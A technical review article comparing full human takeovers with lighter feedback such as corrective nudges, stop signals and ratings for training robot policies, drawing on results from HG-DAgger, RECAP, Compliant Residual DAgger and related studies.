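# Lower-effort human feedback as a substitute for full takeovers in training robots and other agents

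## What a human takeover records and what it costs

Learning from takeovers is a way of training robots, driving systems and other agents that act step by step. A person watches the agent, takes control when it makes a mistake, guides it through a recovery and hands control back. The recorded correction becomes training data. A skilled person has to supervise for as long as the agent runs, so researchers have looked for feedback that takes less effort, such as a light push on the controls, a spoken instruction, a press of a stop button, a rating or a later review of the logs. Whether any of these can replace a takeover depends on what a takeover contains and how the person spends their time.

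One example is a cart that carries boxes down a warehouse aisle between two rows of shelves. Its policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes, such as camera images and distances to the shelves, to how it steers and sets its speed. One run down the aisle is an episode, which ends when the cart arrives, hits something or runs out of time.

### Why demonstrations run out

The simplest way to get such a policy is imitation from demonstrations, also known as behavioural cloning. A skilled driver takes the cart down the aisle many times, and each instant is recorded as an observation from the sensors and the action the driver took. That action is an action label, which shows what the agent should have done in that state. A learning program then fits a policy that predicts the driver's action from the observation.

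Because the driver is skilled, the cart stays near the middle of the aisle in every demonstration, and the data contain almost nothing about what to do a few inches from a shelf. Eventually the fitted policy makes a small error and the cart drifts to the right. The cart is now closer to the shelf than it ever was in the data, so the policy's next prediction is little better than a guess, and the drift grows.

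*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how mistakes can compound when a policy imitates an expert. Let ε be the policy's chance of a mistake at any one step in the states that the expert visits, and T the number of steps in an episode. If mistakes did not affect later states, the policy would make Tε of them on average. They do affect later states, so the average can reach T²ε. The chance of a first mistake during the episode is at most about Tε, and after it the policy may err at every remaining step. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes could rise from 1 to 100. This is a worst case, but on some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow with the square of T.

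### DAgger and HG-DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects labels in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the states it visits, drifts included.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, train again on the whole, and return to step 2.

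In the early rounds, the expert's actions may also drive the cart part of the time. The guarantee is that some policy in the sequence exceeds the expert's cost by roughly uTε instead of T²ε. Here ε is the error on the states the learners visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert acts from then on. In a wide aisle, an expert can undo one bad steering command within a few steps, so u is small. If one bad command can bring down a shelf, u may be as large as T, in which case the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

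Step 3 is awkward for a human expert. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people rely on feedback to steer, and drivers get none if turning the wheel doesn't affect the vehicle. If the system executes the driver's command at some steps and the policy's at others, the driver feels a lag in the controls and may start to overcorrect. Meanwhile, a half-trained policy partly or wholly controls a real machine. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) add in *Expert Intervention Learning* that much of the labelling is wasted because it covers states that neither the expert nor a good learner would enter.

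HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the expert decide when to take over. The expert watches while the cart drives under its base policy, which is the policy before the new feedback. When the expert judges that the cart has entered an unsafe region, the expert takes sole control until the cart is safe again, then gives control back. The system stores action labels only while the expert is driving. After a round of episodes, the engineers retrain the policy on all the data collected so far.

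Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. They compared it with DAgger and plain imitation, starting all three from the same 10,000 demonstration labels and adding about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the plain imitation policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that the real-car tests produced too little data for statistical confidence. They also note that the method does not suit domains where a person cannot quickly spot an unsafe situation and react to it.

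### The four parts of a takeover

Suppose the cart runs straight for forty seconds and then begins to drift towards the shelf. The operator grabs the joystick, steers left, straightens the cart and lets go. HG-DAgger trains the policy on only part of this recording, the steering between the grab and the release.

Spencer and colleagues use the forty quiet seconds, when the operator did nothing, as data. They assume that the operator considers some combinations of state and action good enough, leaves the cart alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it leaves them. On this assumption they fit a cost function, a learned score of how undesirable or unsafe a state or action is. (Ross and colleagues also assign a cost to each action in each state, but theirs is a property of the task that the learner may never observe.) The score has to stay below a threshold during the quiet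 stretch and rise above it in the last moments before the takeover. During the correction, the operator's action has to score lower than any alternative in the same state. The cart then picks the action with the lowest score. It has to stay where the operator is content to leave it alone, but it can drive differently from the operator.

How much approval can one read into inaction? Less than it seems, on the model that Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built of the decision to intervene. The probability of a takeover in their model is

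Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

where Q is the value of an action in state s (high is good here), a is what the operator would do, a′ is what the operator expects the robot to do, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. Their own illustration is a robot moving towards a jar, which may be glass or plastic. In the aisle, an operator may let the cart brush past a shelf of cardboard and grab the joystick at the same distance from a shelf of glassware. An operator who trusts the cart too much will wait too long in front of either. And a clumsy joystick raises c, so more bad driving goes by without a response. A quiet stretch therefore means "not bad enough to be worth the trouble", which is weaker than "good".

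The moment a person takes over is evidence of where danger begins. In HG-DAgger the policy is a set of neural networks, and the spread of their outputs is used to measure its uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues logged this uncertainty at each takeover and set a danger threshold at the average over the last quarter of the log, which came from the best-trained policies. In simulation, the policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when cars started in states below the threshold and 7.5 when they started above it.

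Operators take time to react, so an error starts some way before the takeover marked in the log. This gap is called the intervention delay. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, allow for it by treating the samples just before a takeover as a separate, low-quality class, and they give the takeover itself a high weight in training. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, tested whether a warning system learns more from the states before a correction begins or from those during it. They trained one detector on states in which a person was already correcting a robot arm, and another on the five states before each correction. In ten new runs without a human, the first detector never fired and the second fired every time. Once a person is steering, the states no longer resemble those the robot reaches by itself. Firing in every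 run does not show that the second detector fired at the right times, and on one task it caught only 17 of 36 correction onsets in held-out data. Singh and colleagues add that operators may differ in when they step in. Their operators added adjustments to the robot's own actions and never took over fully, so smaller corrections can also supply timing information.

The operator's steering provides action labels for states the cart got itself into, which the demonstrations lacked. The quality of these labels depends on how the operator steers. *RaC* (2025) has operators return the robot to a familiar region before continuing the task. A heatmap over the camera image shows them where the gripper spent its time in the original demonstrations, so they know where to return. The cart's operator would steer to the middle of the aisle before driving on. The labels get worse for robots with more complicated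 bodies. *ROVE* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, assumes from the outset that takeover recordings are mixed in quality. It cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the robot jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards.

The operator then lets go, judging that the state is safe for the policy again. In *ThriftyDAgger*, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), the robot calls for help and gets control back only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its estimated risk of failing the task is low. The risk limit for handing back is stricter than the one for calling, which keeps control from switching back and forth. They consider human judgement of when to cede control unintuitive and unreliable. However the release is decided, the log has to record it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, want the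 log to show who was in control in each segment, what triggered the takeover, which action the policy proposed, which one the robot executed and the outcome. They count an episode with a takeover as assisted even if the robot finished it alone, so that the cart doesn't get credit for reaching the end of an aisle in which it nearly hit a shelf.

### Where the attention goes

Attention time is the total time a person spends watching, deciding, responding and returning to watching. The cart's operator watches the aisle, notices the drift and decides whether it matters. The operator then reaches for the joystick, gets used to it, steers, hands back control and watches briefly to check that the cart is driving properly. If a box has fallen, the operator also has to walk into the aisle and put it back.

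Most published figures cover only a part of this. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) reports the correction data for two robot pushing tasks as 112.55 and 127.55 seconds of active human control, a budget that leaves out rejected attempts and retries. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. Liu and colleagues define the human's workload by how often the human is in control, although in their system an operator monitors the robot continuously. Hoque and colleagues come closer with a formula for burden,

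B = C × (L + I)

in which C is the expected number of switches to human control in an episode, L the time lost in switching there and back, and I the number of actions the person takes per intervention. It has no term for watching. That is defensible for a system in which the robot does the calling and the person can get on with something else. For HG-DAgger it would leave out the continuous monitoring that Hoque and colleagues themselves hold against human-gated methods.

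An invented example shows how much this can matter. An operator supervises the cart for ten minutes and takes over twice. Each time, the operator needs one second to notice the problem, two to take the joystick, eight to steer and two to hand back control. Dealing with one fallen box takes another minute. The total is 660 seconds of attention, of which 16 are active control. Replacing each takeover with a one-second press of a stop button would save 24 seconds, or under 4%, because the operator still has to watch for just as long. Somebody also has to get a halted cart moving again. The saving would be larger if errors were frequent or corrections long, as they may be early in training or with a robot hand that is difficult to control.

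### The substitutes

People can convey what they want from an agent in many other ways. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 141 papers on the subject and found demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and comparisons among them. Five forms compete with the full takeover:

- A nudge is a small correction added to the agent's own action while the agent keeps control, such as a touch of left steering on top of the cart's command. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) offers operators of a robot hand both this and the full takeover.
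- A language correction is a spoken or typed instruction that changes what the agent is doing: "keep further from the right-hand shelf".
- A stop signal is a one-button halt, from which the cart can learn that something was wrong but not what to do instead.
- A rating judges behaviour as good or bad, or on a scale, and a preference picks the better of two behaviours, say two runs down the same aisle.
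- Retrospective review is the labelling of recorded episodes after they have ended, when someone goes through the day's log and marks where the drift began.

Nudges, spoken corrections and stop signals need a person watching at the right moment, while ratings, preferences and reviews can be given later. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) consider this kind of interactive feedback much easier to give than demonstrations, and stress that the agent need not stop for it and the human need not be present all the time. But someone still has to look at the recordings, and a judgement made in the evening comes too late to stop the cart from hitting the shelf that morning.

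The choice between takeovers and their substitutes depends partly on how much the learner gains from each form of feedback per second of human attention, including time spent watching. Researchers can express this as information gain, the expected reduction, in bits, of the learner's uncertainty. The choice also depends on the safety information lost when nobody takes control: where a competent person would have stepped in, how they would have moved the cart away from the shelf, and when they would have trusted it again.

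## The case for keeping full takeovers

If an operator has to watch the cart anyway, a takeover takes only a few seconds longer than pressing a stop button. The takeover prevents the collision at once and gives the learner an action label in every state the cart passes through. It also shows a complete recovery, from the drift near the shelf back to the middle of the aisle. With only a stop signal or a rating, the learner has to find that recovery some other way. People who hold this view accept that takeovers are a burden, but they would make them rarer or shorter rather than replace them.

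### Where the difficulty lies and how to get past it

Many different steering commands keep a cart off the shelves in a wide aisle, but robot arms often have less room for error. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, focus on "bottlenecks", regions where only a precise sequence of actions makes progress. One of their tasks is to put a pod into a coffee machine, where a small deviation makes the pod hit the rim. They observe that people tend to take over when the arm has trouble entering a bottleneck and let go once it is through. The takeover therefore shows both where the difficulty is and how to get past it. Labelling the same states afterwards would be laborious, because a 30-second run at 20 commands a second contains 600 states, and a person would have to estimate the right arm movement for each.

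In simulated threading and coffee-making tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues found that policies trained on takeover data outperformed policies trained on the same number of samples from full demonstrations. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on eight tasks, six of them on real robots. They gave each base policy either 100 more demonstrations or 100 episodes with takeovers, collected in four rounds with retraining after each. Average success was 25.6% for the base policies, 58.3% with the extra demonstrations and 93.9% with the takeovers. On one simulated task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while takeovers raised it to 90.0%. The real-robot figures come from 25 runs per condition. In the two simulated tasks, a person chose when to take over and when to let go, but a motion-planning program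 made the corrective movements, which were probably cleaner than a person's would have been.

### How training uses the recordings

Takeovers usually make up a small part of the log, so a program that weights all samples equally will learn mostly from the rest. Mandlekar and colleagues proposed intervention-weighted regression, which draws half of every training batch from takeovers and half from everything else. If 5% of the samples come from takeovers, each of them counts 19 times as much as each non-takeover sample.

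Mandlekar and colleagues keep the policy's own actions, which HG-DAgger discards, because a policy retrained without them may change its behaviour a good deal and start making new mistakes where nobody has corrected it. They describe the person as choosing a distribution q over recorded runs τ so as to maximise

E_q[ log R(τ) ] − KL( q ‖ p )

where R is the return (the total reward of a run), p is the distribution of runs that the current policy produces by itself, and KL measures how far q departs from p. Taking over when the policy is about to fail raises the first term. Leaving the policy alone the rest of the time keeps the second small. The program then fits the next policy to q by ordinary imitation, and the extra weight on takeovers expresses the assumption that people step in where it matters most.

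Sirius, the system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues presented in *Robot Learning on the Job*, has a similar sampling rule. According to Ai and colleagues, it gives takeovers half of the sampling probability, demonstrations up to half, and the policy's own actions whatever remains.

The evidence on whether the extra weight helps is mixed. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexHiL*, gave takeovers half the weight when training an arm with a multi-fingered hand. After three rounds the robot pulled a tissue from its pack in 19 of 20 trials and lifted a plush toy in 13 of 20. Without the extra weight it managed 16 and 4. Ai and colleagues got a different result when they compared four ways of using corrections on their two simulated tasks:

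| Training method | Fridge and radio | Picking strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (demonstrations and takeovers only) | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Sirius weighting | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| All data, equal weight | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Learned adjustments added to a frozen base policy | 19.6% | 46.8% |

Dropping the policy's own actions, which Mandlekar and colleagues had warned against, worked best on both tasks, though only narrowly on the first. The comparison did not include intervention-weighted regression. The method in the last row performed poorly, but it learned adjustments from takeovers rather than from nudges that people were asked to give.

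Recordings can be weighted more finely by taking their content into account. *PACER* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot to approach components on computer motherboards for disassembly, and weighted each short sequence of actions by its source and by how much progress it made towards the component. The robot succeeded in 87 of 100 trials, compared with 54 for plain fine-tuning. Operators took control only after an attempt had failed, so takeovers can be useful for training even when they come too late to prevent a failure.

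### RECAP

The most ambitious of these systems comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used a method called RECAP to improve a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a model trained on images and text, which takes instructions in words. The model starts from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. For each new task, such as making espresso, RECAP then proceeds as follows:

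1. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who can take over. Label each episode a success or a failure.
3. Train a second model, the value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Failed episodes get a very low value.
4. Use these predictions to mark each action as an improvement or not, and retrain the policy with the mark as an extra input. When the robot works, it gets the "improvement" mark.

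The mark depends on the action's advantage, which compares predicted progress with the time spent. Suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, 230. The robot has come 70 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. The program marks the action positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. RECAP skips this test for takeovers and marks every human correction positive, which Amin and colleagues call reasonable if experts always provide good corrective actions.

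At making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and cut the failure rate by more than half. These gains come from autonomous runs and takeovers combined, so they do not show how much the takeovers contributed. Amin and colleagues write that taking over disrupts the run, that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections do not improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. In RECAP, the role of takeovers is limited to fixing large mistakes and showing the robot behaviour it might not find by itself. Much of the remaining improvement depends on labelling each episode as a success or failure, a form of rating that takes little human effort.

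### Making takeovers rarer or shorter

Retraining between rounds should make takeovers rarer, because the policy stops making errors that people have already corrected. Across Ai and colleagues' eight tasks, the average number of takeovers per episode fell by 63.4% between the first round and the fourth, and time under human control per episode fell by 72.0%.

Three operators with different amounts of experience also trained a robot arm to hang a mug on a rack, each supervising 25 episodes in each of three rounds. The cumulative share of running time under human control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for the first operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the second and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. The later figures still include the first round. If the rounds were equally long, the averages for the second and third rounds alone would be about 10%, 13% and 14%. By that estimate, the first and third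 operators improved only modestly, and most of the second operator's large drop came from a high starting point.

A program can also decide when to switch control between the policy and the operator. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses a monitor that stores camera images and movements from the runs used to train the policy. Five times a second, the monitor finds the stored images most similar to the current view and checks whether the policy's proposed movements resemble the ones recorded with them. If the proposals fail this check twice in a row, the operator gets control. The policy keeps proposing movements while the operator steers, and it regains control when its proposals pass twice in a row. The check's thresholds come from six successful demonstrations per task that the policy never trained on.

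Tang and Zhi tested this on nine tasks with a two-armed robot, and on seven of them they compared it with switching by hand. Each round used takeovers from five successful episodes per task, and each success rate comes from 25 runs without help. These are the averages after two rounds:

| Added data | Success | Extra human control per task |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 30.9% | none |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | about 466 s |
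| Takeovers, switched by hand | 68.6% | 179.9 s |
| Takeovers, switched automatically | 80.0% | 122.9 s |

Automatic switching used 32% less operator control than manual switching. Tang and Zhi attribute the difference to people keeping control after the recovery is over, which adds data on states the policy can already handle. But manual switching succeeded in one more run out of 25 on each of two tasks, and needed less control time on another. With automatic switching, success on the two longer tasks rose from 28% to 88% and from 8% to 48% over three rounds, but there was no manual switching for comparison.

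In a separate test, the monitor handed over control in all ten runs in which the experimenters had moved a box, and in none of ten undisturbed runs. This result is less reassuring about safety because the test counted a handover as correct up to three seconds after the robot had missed its grasp. That delay is acceptable when the robot is handling a box lid, but too long when it is moving a cart beside a shelf of glassware. Automatic switching also means that the log no longer records when the operator judged that danger had begun.

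*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the correcting to an assistant model. A person demonstrates the task once. The assistant locates the object in the camera image, works out how it has moved since the demonstration, and shifts the demonstrated path to match. It then produces the other starting demonstrations. During training, the assistant and the learning policy take turns at random controlling the robot. The assistant takes control less often in each round, but always controls the robot when it is close to the object. The person steps in only when the task is about to fail.

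Ten people tried Easy-IIL on two simulated tasks, and five of them also tried it on two real ones. Its average success rate was within four percentage points of those of HG-DAgger, intervention-weighted regression and Sirius, while humans supplied a nine to ten times smaller share of the recorded actions. On a workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Easy-IIL averaged between 25 and 38 depending on the task, while the least tiring of the older methods averaged between 57 and 82.

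Part of that saving comes from the starting demonstrations rather than from takeovers, because the count includes those demonstrations and the older methods take them entirely from people. People still had to watch throughout, and the method needs an assistant that can already do the task fairly well. In simulation the assistant succeeded about 92% and 89% of the time, slightly more than the policy trained on 30 runs, and the policy overtook it only with more data.

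The approach's weak point is the time operators spend watching. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only active control and that their operators kept supervising. In the warehouse example, a 72% cut in control time would save less than 12 of the operator's 660 seconds of attention. A monitor that reliably called for help could save far more by letting the operator do something else, but Tang and Zhi did not measure this.

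### Objections from the moment of handover

The robot can jump when an operator takes over if the controls don't match its position. One solution is to keep the two aligned. Ai and colleagues built small motorised arms that follow the policy's movements, so an operator who grips them is already in the right position, and Tang and Zhi do something similar. Han and colleagues instead move the robot arm only by as much as the operator's hand has moved since the takeover began.

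A humanoid robot's pose is harder for an operator to match. In *ROVE*, a supervisor who sees a likely failure first pauses the robot. A second person, wearing motion-capture equipment and a VR headset, then copies the robot's pose as closely as possible before taking control, and a filter smooths the jump caused by any remaining mismatch. Because the pause prevents the harm, the takeover only provides the recovery.

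All this requires equipment and people who can use it. The parts for Ai and colleagues' two-armed controller cost about $1,260, and Han and colleagues' method requires a motion-capture glove and a camera that tracks a hand-held cube. In the cheapest alternative, from Mandlekar and colleagues, remote operators watch the robot in a web browser and steer its arm by holding down a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. They tested it only in simulation because pandemic restrictions kept them from their robots. The three-operator study is encouraging, but too small to establish how much training an operator needs.

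Good equipment doesn't guarantee good corrections. The humanoid's operators often hesitated or pulled the hands back before making progress. *ROVE* trained a policy to imitate these takeovers directly, as HG-DAgger does, and the policy picked up the hesitation and did worse than the base policy on both tasks. Han and colleagues had similar trouble with the plush toy, where training on takeovers without extra weight led to 4 successes in 20, compared with 7 for an equal number of ordinary demonstrations. They therefore give takeovers extra weight and also discard everything before the last takeover in an episode.

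*ROVE* splits each takeover into a period when the operator is getting used to the robot's pose and the recovery that follows. It trains a value function on both, along with the robot's own runs and videos of people doing the tasks. Training gives more weight to outcomes that are better than predicted than to those that are worse, so the function estimates what a good recovery, rather than an average one, can achieve from a given state. The policy then learns which actions in a takeover to favour. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster, in 20 and 30 trials per policy. On average, ROVE also did better than a version of RECAP that marked every action after the settling-in period as good. ROVE still uses takeovers as a source of data but gives up part of the original case for them, because some of their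 action labels are not worth copying.

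## The case for brief corrective nudges

The operators in *ROVE* hesitated because they had to take over the humanoid mid-movement. A nudge requires no handover because the policy stays in control. Supporters argue that nudges therefore give cleaner data than takeovers and preserve the large part of the behaviour that already works.

### How an agent learns from a nudge

While a person is nudging, the agent executes

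a = a_base + Δ

where a_base is the action the base policy proposes and Δ is the person's adjustment. Suppose the cart is close to the right-hand shelf, and count steering to the left as positive. The base policy proposes −2°, which would bring the cart closer still. The operator presses the joystick lightly and adds +5°, so the cart steers at +3° and moves away.

In a takeover, the operator would steer at +3°. HG-DAgger would store +3° as the action label, discard the policy's −2° and retrain the policy to produce +3°. With nudges, engineers usually freeze the base policy and train a much smaller residual policy to predict the adjustment. Here, its training example pairs the view of the shelf with the +5° nudge. The next time the cart drifts, the base policy might output −1.5° and the residual policy +4.5°, so the cart steers at +3° without the operator's help.

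Freezing the base policy preserves what it already does well, but the adjustments only work with the policy they corrected. If engineers later retrain the base policy and it outputs +1° in the same spot, adding the old +5° adjustment will send the cart towards the opposite shelf, whereas the takeover's label of +3° would still be right.

*FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the operator of a robot arm a virtual-reality controller. While the operator holds down a button, the system scales and smooths the controller's movement since the press and adds it to the policy's action. After the operator lets go, the adjustment fades out and the arm returns to its own path. *FlowCorrect* trains a small add-on of about 10,000 parameters inside the frozen policy instead of a separate residual policy. It also records some successful episodes without corrections to preserve the rest of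 the policy's behaviour. On four tabletop tasks, the robot then succeeded in 80% of the cases it had previously failed.

### Directional signals and pushes

Earlier methods needed even less from the trainer than a measured adjustment. In COACH, which Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar proposed in 2015, the trainer only says "more" or "less". *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) gives the rule. For each dimension of the action, the trainer's signal h is −1, 0 or +1, and the program multiplies it by a fixed amount e to get the correction. If e is 2°, one press of "left" teaches a cart to steer about 2° further left in similar states. COACH also learns to predict the trainer's signals, and in the version that *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes, the updates grow when the trainer keeps pressing in the same direction and shrink when the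 presses alternate. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended the method to neural networks.

A "left" correction means that some action further to the left would be better, but COACH treats the result of its fixed step as the best action. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticises this assumption, which does most harm when the program stores old corrections and trains on them again. If the operator pressed "left" when the cart was steering at −4°, a fixed step of 2° makes the stored label −2°. Once the policy has learned to steer at +3° there, training on that label again pulls it back towards the shelf. Users of COACH therefore often keep only recent feedback. The paper proposes treating each correction as defining a set of acceptable actions instead.

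A push on a robot arm can also be evidence about what the person wants. If someone pushes the arm away from their body, the robot can infer that keeping its distance matters more than it had assumed, and replan the rest of the movement. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, compared such a robot with one that yielded to pushes but learned nothing from them. People spent significantly less time and force correcting the robot that learned. The inference was easy, since the robot only had to adjust the weight of one feature, which the experimenters had chosen for each task.

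### Nudges and takeovers through the same handle

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison with takeovers in *Compliant Residual DAgger*. They mounted a handle on the end of a robot arm and programmed the arm to yield like a stiff spring. A push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves the arm about a centimetre off the policy's path. The person holding the handle can feel where the policy is moving the arm. A key on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends, and a sensor records the contact forces.

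In one task, the robot slides its fingers under a book lying flat on a shelf, tips it up and presses it against the shelf wall until it stands. In the other, it fits a thin belt around two pulleys. Xu and colleagues trained a base policy for each task on 150 demonstrations and then collected 50 correction episodes with each method. For takeovers they used the same handle, but the arm went limp and the policy stopped driving it as soon as the correction began. They trained a residual policy on each set of corrections and gave every policy 20 trials:

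| Policy | Book flipping | Belt assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 20% |
| With residual policy trained on takeovers | 55% | 40% |
| With residual policy trained on nudges | 100% | 70% |

The policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, jerky movements, such as pulling the fingers back too early. Xu and colleagues blame the abrupt change of control when a person takes over. If the arm is pressing on something and the person does not instantly apply the same force, the arm jumps, and the log records the jump as part of the correction.

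These figures depended heavily on force sensing and on the design of the residual policy, as well as on the nudges. Without force sensing, the residual policy's success on the books fell to 35%, below that of the base policy. Including the base policy's proposed action in the residual policy's input raised success from 75% to 100% on the books but cut it from 70% to 25% on the belt. The table gives the better version for each task, so a team that had to choose one design in advance would have done worse on one of them.

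Repeated rounds did not help either. Xu and colleagues trained the residual policy on 20 episodes, then updated it after every ten more. People had to push harder as the rounds went on, and the final policy failed every time because it inserted the fingers too high. Training once on all 50 episodes worked much better. In Ai and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, takeovers became rarer with each round.

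### Learning when to do nothing

People nudge at a few critical moments, so a residual policy trained only on those moments has no examples of when to leave the base policy alone. The cart might learn to add 5° to the left near the shelf and keep adding it in the middle of the aisle. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues also train on the uncorrected stretches, labeled as zero adjustment.

The researchers did this for the books. For the belt, where the base policy was weaker, they asked the person to hold the handle throughout 15 of the 50 episodes and mark everything as correction, even when the push was tiny or absent. They found that marking whole episodes this way works better when the base policy is unreliable.

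In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it tried to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Participants could push the arm to the right hole when they saw fit. They thought the robot was learning from them, but it was following planned paths, which headed for the right hole in 25% of runs for half the participants and 75% for the other half. People supervising the weaker robot left 11.3% of its failures uncorrected, compared with 2.8% for the more competent one. They also corrected only 2.0% of the runs that would have succeeded, compared with 9.8% for the more competent robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt and hold a good one to a higher standard.

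If the program labels every unmarked stretch as zero adjustment, failures that people let pass become examples of good behaviour. The study implies that this happens most with a weak policy, the case in which Xu and colleagues preferred to keep a hand on the handle all the time. Even a tiny push during a marked stretch reflects a choice, whereas an unmarked stretch may mean that nobody was paying attention.

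### Using the timing and direction of a nudge

Xu and colleagues train the robot to reproduce the nudges. Singh and colleagues, whose warning detector learned from the moments before a correction, doubt that it should. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), puts a switch g in front of the adjustment r:

a = a_base + g · r

The switch is either 0 or 1, and at 0 the base policy acts alone. For each task, a person supervises eight to ten episodes and adds adjustments with a handheld controller. Training then has three parts:

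1. The warning detector learns when to turn the switch on.
2. A program finds which of the arm's seven joints people tend to move together. Two or three such combinations account for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections, so the robot searches only among those.
3. The robot practises on its own, trying adjustments in these directions while the switch is on. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, then selects the adjustments that lead to success.

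Over three precision tasks with 12 trials each, ARC raised success from 12 of 36 with the base policy to 27 of 36. A residual policy that copied the nudges directly succeeded in 11. Singh and colleagues point out that a sensible-looking correction can still go wrong later, for example if it places one cup well but knocks over another. However, the copying policy could move all seven joints freely, while ARC was confined to the directions people had used. They also trained a copying policy with the same restriction, but compared only its predicted adjustments with ARC's, which were typically almost four times smaller.

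Copying nudges therefore worked well for Xu and colleagues but failed here. Xu and colleagues had about five times as many correction episodes, as well as force sensing and a handle on the arm itself, and any of these could explain the difference. ARC needs fewer corrections because the robot practises by itself, but some of the adjustments it tries will be wrong. The switch limits this practice to a small part of each run, 8.5% of the time when inserting a marker into a groove and 21.3% when stacking cups. Mistakes are acceptable with cups, but a cart practising beside a shelf of glassware could do expensive damage in that time.

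### Recording what the policy would have done

A nudge gives the learner both the policy's proposed action and the person's correction. A takeover can provide the same comparison if the system records what the policy proposed. Two methods from 2026 do this, and their results suggest that the comparison may matter more than how little the person intervenes.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, also try to remove the need for a person to watch constantly. Their robot plugs connectors into sockets, and its base policy predicts the forces on the arm. If the measured forces differ too much from the prediction, the robot stops and calls for help. A person then guides the limp arm through the insertion, starting about 8 centimetres above the socket. The program finds the nearest point on the policy's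 own path and bends the stretch leading up to that point so that the path joins the demonstration smoothly. The residual policy learns the differences between this edited path and the base policy's proposals, with zero adjustment before the bend.

A residual policy trained on edited paths averaged 77.2% success across five tasks, two of them simulated, compared with 31.6% for HG-DAgger. Fine-tuning the base policy on the same kind of edited paths gave 40.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from training a separate residual policy. On the real USB connector task, however, the residual policy succeeded only 22% of the time.

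The alarm caught every failure, but Huang and colleagues set its thresholds to do so, so the only real finding is that 98.8% of its alarms were genuine. They expect one person to be able to supervise several robots, which would save far more attention than a shorter correction, but they did not time any operators. A force alarm also needs contact. It suits a plug that misses its socket, but on the cart it would go off only when the cart hit the shelf.

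*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to get the operator to act earlier. The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion in the workspace and updates it twice a second. If the plan looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot carries it out. The policy keeps planning in the background, and the program pairs each rejected plan with what the operator did from the same position. The policy then learns from these pairs to favour the operator's movement over its own plan.

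With five correction episodes per condition, average success on four tasks was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger without the preview. For a vision-language-action model on three of the tasks, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. Jiang and colleagues also trained a residual policy on the takeovers they had used for HG-DAgger, and it averaged 51.0%, a modest gain. In Ai and colleagues' two simulated tasks, learned adjustments did much worse than HG-DAgger.

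A further test separated the preview from the training method. These are the averages over the four tasks, using the fewest starting demonstrations:

| Training method | Takeovers without preview | Takeovers with preview | Three episodes without, two with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Pairs of rejected plans and corrections | 31% | 54% | 12% |
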